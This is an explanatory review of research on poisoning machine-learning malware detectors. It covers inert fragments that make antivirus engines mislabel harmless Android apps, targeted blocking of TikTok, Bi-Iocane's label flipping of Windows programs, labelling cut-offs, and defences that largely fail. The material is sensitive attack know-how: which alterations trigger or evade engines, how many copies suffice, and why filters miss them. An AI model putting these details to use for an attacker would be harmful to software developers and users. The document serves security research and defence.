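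The strongest design would probably fail against a company that used the filter, because the filter would remove almost all of the poison before training. An attacker would do better with one of the quieter designs, which were slightly less successful, or almost equally successful on the 2024 data, and kept most of their poison in the training set. Two other filters caught more of the quiet poison in some cases, but they also caught the strong designs more often than the quiet ones.

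Severi and colleagues' inconspicuous mark had let through only about one marked malware file in six when the attacker could change just 17 features. In the new study, with the same limit, it let through 87% on the 2018 data. Much of the difference came from placing the mark on harmless programs that resembled malware. With randomly chosen programs, it let through 47%. The choice of programs mattered even more on the 2024 data, where no design got more than 18% of marked malware through when the programs were random.

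As in Kaspersky's experiments, the poisoned detectors looked normal in standard tests. Their accuracy on ordinary files was always between 97.5% and 98.9%.

Utomo and colleagues changed only the numbers that describe each file, not the programs themselves. In Severi and colleagues' test, fewer than half of the malicious files still worked after the mark was added, so an attacker with real malware would probably succeed less often than the table shows. The success rates also come from detectors trained on all the poison, including any that the filter would have removed. For the quieter designs, this makes little difference when the filter finds 1% of the poison, but it could matter more when the filter finds 29%.

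## Android apps, 2025: a harmless app labelled as malware

A detector that learns from antivirus verdicts can also learn to block a harmless program. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed this with Android apps in *Trust Under Siege* (2025, revised 2026). They added an inert fragment to harmless apps so that antivirus engines would class them as malware, then simulated training detectors on such labels. In one test, five wrong labels among about 33,000 made some detectors block the ordinary version of TikTok.

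### How many alarms make a label

Android malware detectors need a steady supply of newly labelled apps. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, trained a decision-tree detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. It missed fewer than 2% of malicious apps from those two years but about half of those from 2016 and 2017. They took the labels for their collection of just over a million apps from VirusTotal.

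According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, anyone can submit a file to the service, which may pass it on to paying customers. VirusTotal gives no overall verdict, so researchers have to decide how many engines must flag an app before they label it malicious. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes another large Android dataset, gives the example of an app that 34 of 72 engines flag.

Researchers who label files with VirusTotal usually choose a cut-off, the number of engines that must flag a file for it to count as malicious. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their labelling, 82 used a cut-off, and 50 of those set it at one engine. Haque and colleagues required four alarms, treated apps with none as harmless and left out apps with one to three. *Assessing the Capability of Android Dynamic Analysis Tools* (2025) required ten.

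No cut-off suits every dataset or stays accurate for long. *Maat* (2020) compared several on hand-labelled apps. For recent apps, requiring three or four alarms gave more accurate labels than requiring one alarm or alarms from half of the engines. The accuracy of these rules also changed noticeably between July and November 2019, because the engines kept changing their verdicts. Zhu and colleagues found that any cut-off from 2 to 39 kept most labels stable, but they warned that a stable label can still be wrong. Some engines often flagged harmless programs whose makers had scrambled the code, which legitimate companies do to prevent copying.

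*MH-1M* notes that a higher cut-off makes the "malicious" label more reliable but leaves more real malware without it. *ThreatIntel-Andro* (Li, Bai and Xu, 2025) criticises widely used Android datasets for relying heavily on VirusTotal's combined results.

All these errors occur without an attacker. Requiring alarms from several engines protects a dataset from one engine's mistake, but protects it much less from an attacker who can make many engines raise the same alarm.

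### A fragment that the features leave out

AndroVenom, a method by Lan and colleagues, adds fragments to a harmless app that many antivirus engines already recognised as malicious. The fragments do nothing inside the app, so it behaves as it did before. An engine that searches files for known fragments finds one and flags the whole app. The alarm is reasonable in a way, since the engine has correctly identified a fragment on its list.

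Detectors that learn from these labels don't examine everything in an app. They work from a summary of it, and Lan and colleagues tested three kinds:

- **Drebin** lists such things as the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains.
- **MaMaDroid** records how often one type of function call follows another.
- **MalScan** maps which functions call which others and measures how central each one is, much as a sociologist might look for the best-connected people in a town.

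None of the three summaries covers the part of the app that held the fragment, so the altered app had the same features as the original. An ordinary set of harmless features therefore appeared in the training data with the label "malicious". Kaspersky's DeepQuarantine had a similar gap, because its labels came from a system that scanned the whole message, while the filter learned only from the headers.

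*Weaponizing Ground Truth*, the 2026 study of Windows programs, calls AndroVenom the first poisoning attack on the labelling stage, to its authors' knowledge. It also points out that AndroVenom depends on a known blind spot in the detectors' features. Doctored files received by antivirus companies from about 2009 had already exploited trust in other companies' verdicts, but those files caused errors in the antivirus products themselves.

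Lan and colleagues tested whether engines would give the wrong labels. They started with 20,769 harmless apps from 50 categories of Google's app store and could take apart and rebuild 20,284 of them without errors. They then submitted 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged all 160, with an average of 13 out of 62 engines raising an alarm. The malware names the engines gave matched the family that each fragment came from.

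Rebuilding an app changes it slightly even when no fragment is added, which alone might have caused the alarms. To check, the researchers also submitted all 20,284 apps rebuilt without the fragment, and no engine flagged any of them. A comparison group this large leaves little doubt that the fragment caused the alarms.

An app with 13 alarms would count as malicious under most of the labelling rules above, including cut-offs of one, four and ten. A rule that required alarms from half the engines would have prevented the false label, but *Maat* found that rule less accurate than a cut-off of three or four on recent apps. The engines were all reacting to the same fragment, so the 13 alarms weren't independent evidence about the app. Requiring alarms from unrelated companies, as Joyce and colleagues did, wouldn't solve this, because their engines can recognise the same fragment.

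To avoid contaminating other people's datasets, the researchers used only 160 altered apps and marked each one on VirusTotal as part of an experiment. For the same reason, they only simulated the poisoning that followed.

### Five variants of TikTok

The targeted test used about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious. Lan and colleagues randomly divided the apps ten times, training each detector on four fifths and testing it on the rest. Each time, they added TikTok variants labelled as malware to the training data and checked whether the detector blocked the real TikTok. Detectors trained without the variants never blocked it.

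Three of the detectors used Drebin's features. One was linear and added up a weight for each feature. Another used boosted trees, which are decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the third was a neural network. With five variants, or 0.015% of the training data, and a false-positive rate of 1%, the linear detector and the boosted trees blocked TikTok in all ten runs, and the neural network blocked it in eight.

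The poisoning hardly affected other apps. At the same false-positive rate, the share of malware these detectors caught changed by about one percentage point, even when the researchers used up to 1,000 variants.

The attack was less reliable when the researchers set a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is closer to what makers of malware detectors usually want. Five variants then had no effect on the linear detector or the boosted trees, though the neural network still blocked TikTok in six of ten runs. A lower false-positive rate requires a higher threshold, so the variants may no longer raise TikTok's score enough to cross it.

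The detectors using the two other feature sets, MaMaDroid and MalScan, each combined with a large group of decision trees, were easier to poison at the strict setting. With five variants, the MaMaDroid detector blocked TikTok in nine runs and the MalScan detector in eight.

Adding more variants helped against some detectors but not others. With 100 variants at the 0.1% setting, the boosted trees blocked TikTok in eight runs, while the linear detector still never did. The neural network blocked it in only three runs, fewer than with five variants. Lan and colleagues suggest that boosted trees are flexible enough to learn an exception for one app while classifying the rest normally. Chance probably also affected the results, because each test set had only about 4,150 harmless apps. A false-positive rate of 0.1% meant about four false alarms, so one or two unusual apps could move the threshold.

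The boosted trees are the most relevant case for a company that wants few false alarms. At the 0.1% setting, they caught about 85% of malware before any poisoning, while the other four detectors caught between 55% and 68%. A hundred variants were usually enough to make the boosted trees block TikTok, though they made up only 0.3% of the training data, and five were not enough.

### How false labels on harmless apps let malware through

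Lan and colleagues also tested an indiscriminate attack, which had no particular target. They labelled random harmless apps in the training data as malicious. The table shows how much malware each detector then caught, with the threshold always set for a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | No poisoning | 1% of training data | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 92.4% | 91.4% | 86.5% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
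| Drebin, boosted trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| MaMaDroid | 85.8% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| MalScan | 88.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

In the first row, the linear detector catches 924 of 1,000 malicious apps before the attack and misses 76. When 10% of the training data is poisoned, it catches 746 and misses 254. It blocks ten of 1,000 harmless apps in both cases, because the researchers reset the threshold to keep that number fixed.

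Only harmless apps were mislabelled, but the detector missed more malware. Training on the wrong labels raises the scores of many ordinary apps, so the threshold has to rise to keep the false-positive rate fixed, as in the earlier example.

The same poisoning causes false alarms if the maker holds the detection rate constant instead. When the researchers required the linear detector to catch 95% of malware, its false-positive rate rose from 1.7% without poisoning to 6.0% with 10% of the training data poisoned. The boosted trees' false-positive rate rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides whether the attack mostly harms people with harmless apps or people exposed to malware.

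At the highest level of poisoning, the neural network lost almost half its detection rate, while the boosted trees lost about five percentage points. To reach the 20% level, an attacker would need to get 6,575 harmless apps mislabelled as malware, about 40% of all the harmless apps in the training data.

The table in *Trust Under Siege* shows losses of two points or less when 1% of the data is poisoned, although the paper emphasises how much damage that amount can do. The losses were greater at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The neural network fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, but part of that drop may be chance because its results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 13.5 points). The boosted trees lost only 1.3 points.

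In a smaller experiment, with eight wrong labels among 800 training apps, the neural network's detection rate fell more sharply, by about 20 percentage points at the 0.1% false-alarm setting. But the experiment was too small to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because each test set had only 100 harmless apps and a single false alarm would be a rate of 1%.

### Comparing each app with its neighbours

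Lan and colleagues tested whether a detector's maker could find the wrong labels before training by using a filter called Deep k-NN. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced the filter for image recognition. For each training example, the filter finds the $k$ other examples with the most similar features. It discards the example if its label differs from the most common label among those neighbours.

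It found 799 of 800 poisoned images in one test and discarded only 0.6% of the clean ones. In another test, it found all 510 poisoned images but discarded 4.3% of the clean ones.

The filter did much worse on apps. The next table shows results for two of the detectors, with 3 or 11 neighbours. The TikTok columns show how often the detector blocked the app after training on data with 100 variants. The last three columns show how much malware the detector caught when nobody had poisoned the data, and so how much detection is lost by using the filter as a precaution.

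| Detector and false-positive rate | TikTok blocked, no filter | 3 neighbours | 11 neighbours | Malware caught, no filter | 3 neighbours | 11 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 0.1% | 80% | 30% | 0% | 88.2% | 85.3% | 72.6% |
| Boosted trees, 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.6% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| MaMaDroid, 0.1% | 100% | 70% | 0% | 58.9% | 35.3% | 12.1% |
| MaMaDroid, 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.4% | 81.1% | 70.1% |

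At the stricter rate, the filter with 11 neighbours protected TikTok completely, but the MaMaDroid detector then caught only about one malicious app in eight, too few to be useful. At the looser rate, the filter reduced detection without protecting TikTok at all. The neural network, which is not in the table, blocked TikTok more often with the filter than without it.

Lan and colleagues think the filter failed because the variants were so similar to one another. The filter compares each variant with its nearest neighbours, which are other variants with the same wrong label, so the label appears correct.

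Peri and colleagues had advised making $k$ more than twice the number of poisoned examples, so that the poison can never form a majority among the neighbours. For 100 variants, that means more than 200 neighbours, but the Android test used at most 11. The test therefore shows that the filter fails with a small $k$, as its designers expected, but not whether it would work with a large one.

A large $k$ might greatly reduce detection, though. Each malware family in the dataset had only 100 to 114 apps, so a malicious app's 200 nearest neighbours would have to include many apps from outside its family. If most of those were harmless, the filter would discard real malware. Detection already fell sharply when $k$ rose from 3 to 11.

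Eleven neighbours would satisfy the rule against the attack using five variants, because each variant could have at most four others among its neighbours. But Lan and colleagues report the filter's results only for 100 variants, so its effect on their smallest attack is unknown.

### From the simulation to a real dataset

The label test used real apps and real antivirus engines, but in the tests on detectors, the researchers assigned the wrong labels themselves. The indiscriminate test used real harmless apps. For the TikTok test, the researchers made each variant by slightly changing the list of numbers that describes the app, without building a working app to match. An attacker targeting a real detector would need variants that could be rebuilt and that antivirus engines would flag. The researchers couldn't rebuild about 2% of their harmless apps, and some developers add checks that make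 an altered app behave differently.

TikTok was also the only target, and this one example can't show whether an app with more unusual features would be easier to single out or harder to get blocked.

The simulation also assumes that the mislabelled apps get into the training data. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that VirusTotal receives more than a million files a day. But a dataset's makers use only some of them. If they picked 20,000 malicious apps at random from a million, about one in 50 of the attacker's apps would be included. Some datasets don't take their apps from VirusTotal at all. Haque and colleagues got theirs from AndroZoo, a separate repository of Android apps, so an app submitted only to VirusTotal might never reach them.

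In the indiscriminate test, the researchers replaced correct labels with wrong ones. A real attacker would add mislabelled copies, and the originals could still be in the training data with their correct labels. Identical features would then appear with both labels, which would probably weaken the attack. Similarly, several genuine versions of TikTok labelled harmless might outweigh five variants labelled as malware.

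Such contradictions could also help a defender. Lan and colleagues plan to study filters that search for apps with nearly identical features but conflicting labels. They also suggest extending the features to cover the part of the app that held the fragment, so that a detector could learn to associate the "malicious" label with the fragment instead of with the app's ordinary features.

Another option is to use developers' digital signatures. Every Android app carries one, and altering the app invalidates it, so an antivirus company could keep a list of trusted signatures and never block apps that have them. This would protect TikTok even if the detector had learned to label it as malware. It would give less protection to apps from a new developer whose signature wasn't yet on the list.

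### Rivals and censors

The motive Lan and colleagues stress most is harming a competitor. If security products keep labelling an app as malware, people may hesitate to install it, and its maker may lose customers while analysts work out that the alarms are false. The maker of TikTok could probably get antivirus companies to correct the mistake quickly, but a small developer might wait much longer, like the one who couldn't even submit the quarantined programs to Microsoft for review.

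Their more extreme example is a state that poisons training data to censor legitimate software in the name of national security. Poisoning would make more sense for a government that couldn't simply order its country's app stores to remove an app, or for one that wanted the block to look like the independent judgment of security companies. Lan and colleagues present such attacks as a possibility and give no case of a state or a rival company trying one.

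## Windows programs, 2026: one method tested in both directions

Lan and colleagues tested only whether harmless apps could be made to get the label "malware". In September 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues tested both directions on Windows programs in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. Their method, Bi-Iocane, alters malware so that antivirus engines label it harmless, and alters harmless programs so that engines label them malware. In controlled tests, detectors trained on those labels made both errors most of the time. On VirusTotal, the altered harmless programs drew enough alarms to count as malware, but the altered malware still counted as malware.

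### A small pattern in a large file

Antivirus engines still rely heavily on short patterns found in earlier malware. An engine flags a file that contains such a pattern, even if the rest of the file is ordinary, and may pass the same file without it. A learned detector usually works from a summary of the whole file. With EMBER's features, for example, that summary has more than two thousand numbers, and a small change to the file affects only a few of them. The engine's label can therefore reverse while the learned detector's input stays almost the same.

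The detector then learns from a file that resembles the original program but has the opposite label. After enough such examples, it misclassifies the unaltered original.

AndroVenom depended on a part of the app that the detectors' features left out, but Bi-Iocane does not need such a gap. The attacker in the study knows nothing about the detector's features, learning method or training data. StingRay's attackers did badly with so little knowledge, and they had to work out which features to imitate. Bi-Iocane starts from a copy of the target, which already has nearly all of its features.

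Yang and colleagues first tried to reverse the verdicts of 13 antivirus engines, one at a time. They got malware labelled harmless in 83% to 99% of attempts, depending on the engine, averaging 91%. They got harmless programs labelled as malware on only ten engines, with an average success rate of 86% on those ten. If the other three are counted as zero, the average across all 13 is 66%.

Causing false alarms also required larger changes. The researchers altered about 0.13% of a harmless program on average, but only about 0.0009% of a malicious one. Removing an engine's alarm was therefore easier than causing a false one, at least when only one engine's verdict counted.

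### Sixty targets and eight detectors

The main experiment used 241,070 Windows programs, almost exactly half of them malicious. The researchers trained detectors on 70% of the files, used 10% to choose the best version of each detector and kept 20% for testing.

They chose eight detectors that examine files in six different ways. One uses EMBER's summary numbers, two read the raw bytes, and one looks at the file's headers and structure. Another reads the program's instructions in order, and another maps how its parts connect. The last two convert the file to an image and classify that.

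The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs that the detectors all classified correctly before the attack. For each target, the researchers added between 5 and 100 altered copies, each slightly different, to the training data and retrained every detector from scratch. An attack succeeded if the retrained detector misclassified the original program.

The altered copies served only as training examples, so they did not have to work. The attacker would use the original malware, which still works. Severi and colleagues' earlier backdoors were more limited, because the attacker's malware had to run with the mark on it.

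### Which error was easier to cause?

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the eight detectors. In the first pair of columns, the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone. In the second pair, they came from all 13 engines, and a file counted as malicious if any engine flagged it.

| Altered copies per target | Defender: malware passed | Defender: harmless blocked | 13 engines: malware passed | 13 engines: harmless blocked |
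|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.58% | 74.58% | 54.17% | 58.33% |
| 10 | 78.75% | 80.83% | 69.58% | 71.25% |
| 25 | 92.50% | 88.75% | 83.73% | 80.42% |
| 50 | 93.75% | 95.83% | 85.41% | 81.25% |
| 100 | 98.36% | 97.47% | 96.66% | 87.50% |

Neither error was consistently easier to cause. With Defender's labels and only five copies, the success rate was 20 percentage points higher for false alarms than for misses, but with 100 copies the two rates were almost equal. With 13 engines and 100 copies, the rate was about nine points higher for misses.

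Each percentage covers 240 attempts, with 30 targets tested on each of eight detectors. In the bottom row, with 13 engines, 8 attempts to hide malware failed, compared with 30 attempts to block a harmless program. But each set of 240 attempts involved only 30 programs, so a few unusual programs could account for much of the gap.

The attack got 87.50% of harmless targets blocked in the 13-engine test, compared with 97.47% in the Defender test. Yang and colleagues think the rate was lower because they inserted material for every engine they knew how to trigger, which made the altered copies less like the originals and so taught the detector less about the originals. But their labelling rule required only one alarm, so the copies that triggered Defender would have counted as malware in the 13-engine test too. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that using more engines protects harmless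 programs.

The results also varied widely between detectors. With Defender's labels and five copies per target, the detector based on EMBER's features misjudged all 60 programs, while one of the image detectors misjudged 14.

None of these results were measured under a strict limit on false alarms. The unpoisoned detectors had an average F1 score of 97.43%. On a test set that is half malware, this means about 26 mistakes per 1,000 files, so their false-positive rates were probably well above the 0.1% that makers of malware detectors often want. A stricter limit would make it harder to get a harmless program blocked, as it sometimes did with TikTok, and easier to get malware through.

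### What a poisoning ratio of 0.06% means

The paper emphasises that the attack needs only 0.06% of the training data per target, which is the 100 copies in the bottom row in a training set of about 169,000 files. But the researchers attacked all 60 targets together, so the detectors in that row learned from about 6,000 altered files, or 3.7% of the training data.

Better evidence for the smaller figure comes from two tests, one targeting the ransomware WannaCry and the other the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 copies, all eight detectors misjudged the target in both tests, whether the labels came from Defender or from 13 engines. With five copies, about 0.004% of the training data, four detectors passed WannaCry. Five blocked Kaspersky's program when the labels came from Defender, and six blocked it when they came from 13 engines. These tests show that 0.06%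 can be enough for a single target, but with only one program in each direction, they give little indication of how often it is enough.

The study also can't show whether an attacker would need the same share of a larger training set, because it used only one size. Companies train malware detectors on tens to hundreds of millions of files, according to *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020). In a set of 100 million, 0.06% would be 60,000 copies of one program. If the number of copies matters more than their share, far fewer might be enough.

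The attack hardly affected the detectors' performance on ordinary files. In the tests with only WannaCry as the target, the average F1 score fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, or roughly 75 extra mistakes on the 48,000 test files. With 60 targets and far more poison, it fell by 0.08 points or less. Differences this small probably come mostly from normal variation between training runs. One detector's score fell by 0.54 points in one test and rose by 0.62 in another. A maker watching F1 would therefore have no reason to suspect poisoning.

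### The same changes on VirusTotal

To see whether the labels would change outside their own set-up, the researchers submitted 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered malware programs to VirusTotal, along with the originals. The average number of engines that flagged each program rose from 0 to 25.90 for the harmless programs and fell from 52.40 to 29.43 for the malware.

Yang and colleagues write that dataset makers commonly label a file malicious if about ten or more engines flag it. By that rule, the typical altered harmless program would enter a dataset as malware, while the typical altered malware would keep its correct label. These are averages, so individual files may have fallen on the other side of the threshold.

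The harmless programs triggered many more than the ten engines the researchers had learned to trigger. One likely reason is that engines share technology. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six engines, any two of which gave almost identical daily verdicts on about 98% of files. A pattern that triggers one engine in such a group will probably trigger the others. The malware also lost more alarms than the 13 engines could account for, though it started with more than 50.

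The researchers estimate that altering malware for about 70 engines would still change only 0.063% of a file, so complete success on VirusTotal might be possible. But the estimate covers only the size of the change, and they didn't test whether one file could get past all 70 engines at once.

The malware in this test was unusually well known, with more than 50 engines flagging it before any changes. Some of the study's malware came from SOREL-20M, whose files date from 2017 to early 2019. An attacker with new malware might start with far fewer alarms, or with none, like some of the files Joyce and colleagues collected. The test therefore shows that it is hard to get well-known malware labeled harmless, but it may overstate the difficulty for new malware.

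### How many engines must agree

The two directions also differ because of the rule that combines the engines' verdicts into one label. Suppose a file is labelled malicious when at least $t$ engines flag it. An attacker who wants a clean program labelled malicious must cause $t$ false alarms. If $d$ engines flag his malware, he must stop $d - t + 1$ of them from flagging it to get it labelled harmless.

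The table applies this to the VirusTotal test, taking $d$ as 52 and the number of engines as 70.

| Rule for "malicious" | False alarms needed | Average harmless program, 26 alarms | Alarms to remove | Average malware, 29 alarms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any engine | 1 | Labelled malicious | 52 | Labelled malicious |
| Ten engines | 10 | Labelled malicious | 43 | Labelled malicious |
| Forty engines | 40 | Labelled harmless | 13 | Labelled harmless |
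| All engines | 70 | Labelled harmless | 0 | Labelled harmless |

A low cut-off makes a false alarm easy to induce and a miss hard, while a high cut-off does the opposite. If every engine had to agree, the malware would count as harmless even before anyone altered it. For malware with 52 alarms, the two attacks need about the same number of changed verdicts when the cut-off is around 27. For malware that only 12 engines flag, this happens at a cut-off of six or seven, and under the ten-engine rule the attacker would have to remove only three alarms to cause a miss.

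The success rates for single engines also give a rough estimate for the 13-engine set-up, if each engine reacts independently and changes meant for one don't affect another.

| Rule with 13 engines | Harmless programs labelled malicious | Malware labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Any engine | Nearly all | 28% |
| Ten engines | 17% | Nearly all |
| All engines | None | Nearly all |

The 28% and the 17% are probably too low, because engines are not really independent, but they still affect how the main results look. The 96.66% success rate for malware applies to 30 programs that all 13 engines already labelled harmless after the changes. Under the researchers' "any engine" rule, an attacker who wanted to protect one particular piece of malware would often fail before training began, while one who wanted to block a harmless program would rarely fail at that stage.

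The ten-engine rule also has opposite effects in the two tables, because ten is a small share of 70 engines but a large share of 13. A dataset maker therefore can't judge a cut-off without knowing the total number of engines.

Most researchers use low cut-offs. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) requires four alarms, which it describes as the usual practice, and *MH-1M* recommends four for Android apps after comparing cut-offs from one to eight. Low cut-offs make it harder to hide well-known malware, but they also make it easier to get harmless programs falsely labelled as malware.

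### Leaving doubtful files out

A dataset maker can also use two cut-offs and discard the files in between. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) labelled a file harmless if no engine flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did. *RS-Del* (2023) describes another dataset with nearly the same rule. Files with 26 or 29 alarms fall between the cut-offs, so the typical altered program from the VirusTotal test would not enter the training data with either label.

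But this protection also discards malware that many engines miss, and a detector needs examples of it. Anderson and Roth called EMBER a relatively "easy" dataset for this reason. Zhu and colleagues also found that labels based on 40 alarms are unstable. Over about a year, 30% of their files changed label at least once with a cut-off of 40, compared with 3% with a cut-off of two.

The newer EMBER2024 discards fewer files because Joyce and colleagues set the upper cut-off at only five unrelated engines. Even after they discounted related engines, a harmless program with 26 alarms would probably pass that cut-off and be wrongly labelled malware, while malware with 29 would keep its correct label. A dataset maker can avoid more wrong labels of both kinds by widening the middle group of discarded files, but this leaves fewer difficult files for training.

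### Six defences

Yang and colleagues also tested six existing defences against the attack with 100 copies per target. Five rank the training files by how suspicious they look, and the researchers removed the most suspicious 5% from each class. The sixth, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into five parts, trains a detector on each and combines the detectors' votes.

With labels from 13 engines, 92.08% of attacks succeeded without a defence. The strongest defence, which looks for files with an unusual training error, reduced this to 82.14%, and the weakest reduced it to 86.67%. With Defender's labels, the defences reduced success from 97.92% to between 88.54% and 93.13%. The researchers didn't report misses and false alarms separately, so the results don't show whether the defences worked better against one error than the other.

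The filters removed about 4,400 files from each class, which would have been enough to stop the attack completely, since each class contained only about 3,000 altered copies. Most of the files they removed must have been genuine. Most of the filters look for training examples that stand out from the rest or share a hidden mark, and the altered copies did neither, because they looked much like ordinary programs.

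Some combinations of defence and detector did better. The defence based on training error reduced the attack's success rate against one image detector from 100% to 55%. Other combinations made attacks more successful. The five-way vote raised the success rate against one of the detectors that read raw bytes from 86.67% to 95%. A maker would have to test a defence on its own detector before relying on it.

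### Checking where files come from

The researchers recommend changes to how files are collected rather than to training. They advise dataset makers to record where each file came from, distinguish public submissions from trusted collections, and treat antivirus verdicts as only one kind of evidence for a label. These steps would help most with established programs, which dataset makers can get directly from the developers, and less with new malware, which often turns up in public submissions first.

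Harang and Rudd describe the labels in SOREL-20M, one of the study's sources of malware, as the product of multiple sources and internal validation. An attacker who changed only the antivirus verdicts might not change labels made this way, although nobody has tested Bi-Iocane against them.

Another recommendation is to find near-duplicates and limit their number or their weight in training. This is promising because the attack becomes much stronger with more copies. Dataset makers usually remove only exact duplicates, as *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) notes. They compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one byte changes, so slightly different copies get through. Fuzzy hashes give similar files similar fingerprints, but the dataset maker then has to choose a similarity threshold. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025)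 warns that a badly chosen threshold will either miss related files or group unrelated ones.

Joyce and colleagues used a fuzzy hash to filter EMBER2024, discarding any file too similar to one they had already chosen from the same week. They cite an evaluation in which their similarity threshold wrongly matched unrelated files 0.00181% of the time. If 100 altered copies of one program arrived together, this check might leave only one. The smallest attack in the attack study used five copies per target, so the effect of a single copy is unknown, but the results at five and ten suggest that the effect would be weaker.

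Removing near-duplicates may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* tested this for programs that sort malware into families. Accuracy hardly changed when the programs used lists of features, but it fell by ten percentage points when they used images of the same files. Part of the earlier accuracy with images may have come from testing on copies of the training files.

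### Checking labels again

Yang and colleagues also recommend looking more closely at files on which engines disagree, files near the cut-off and files whose labels change suddenly. An analyst could examine such a file by hand or run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage.

The altered harmless programs would qualify because the engines disagreed about them, with only about 26 of 70 flagging them. They might not qualify as borderline cases, because 26 is far above the cut-off of ten. A sandbox could then show that the programs do nothing harmful. It would be less reliable for altered malware, because a copy that no longer runs properly may also appear harmless.

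Rescanning files later may not expose these labels. Zhu and colleagues found that more than half of all changes in engines' verdicts reversed the next day, and they advise scanning a file on three consecutive days to remove such errors. But a verdict caused by a pattern in the file may stay the same until the antivirus company changes its rule. Rescanning a large collection is also slow because, as *Maat* points out, VirusTotal doesn't rescan stored files automatically and limits academic users' daily requests.

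Yang and colleagues tested none of these checks. As in the Android study, they put the altered files into the training data themselves, but a real dataset maker might never select those files. EMBER2024, for example, randomly selects 15,000 malicious and 15,000 harmless files in the most common Windows format each week.

The researchers also chose the main test's targets from the part of the collection they kept out of training. In a real training set, correctly labelled copies of a widely used program might outweigh the altered ones, as with TikTok. New malware, or a new program from a small developer, would have few or no such copies.
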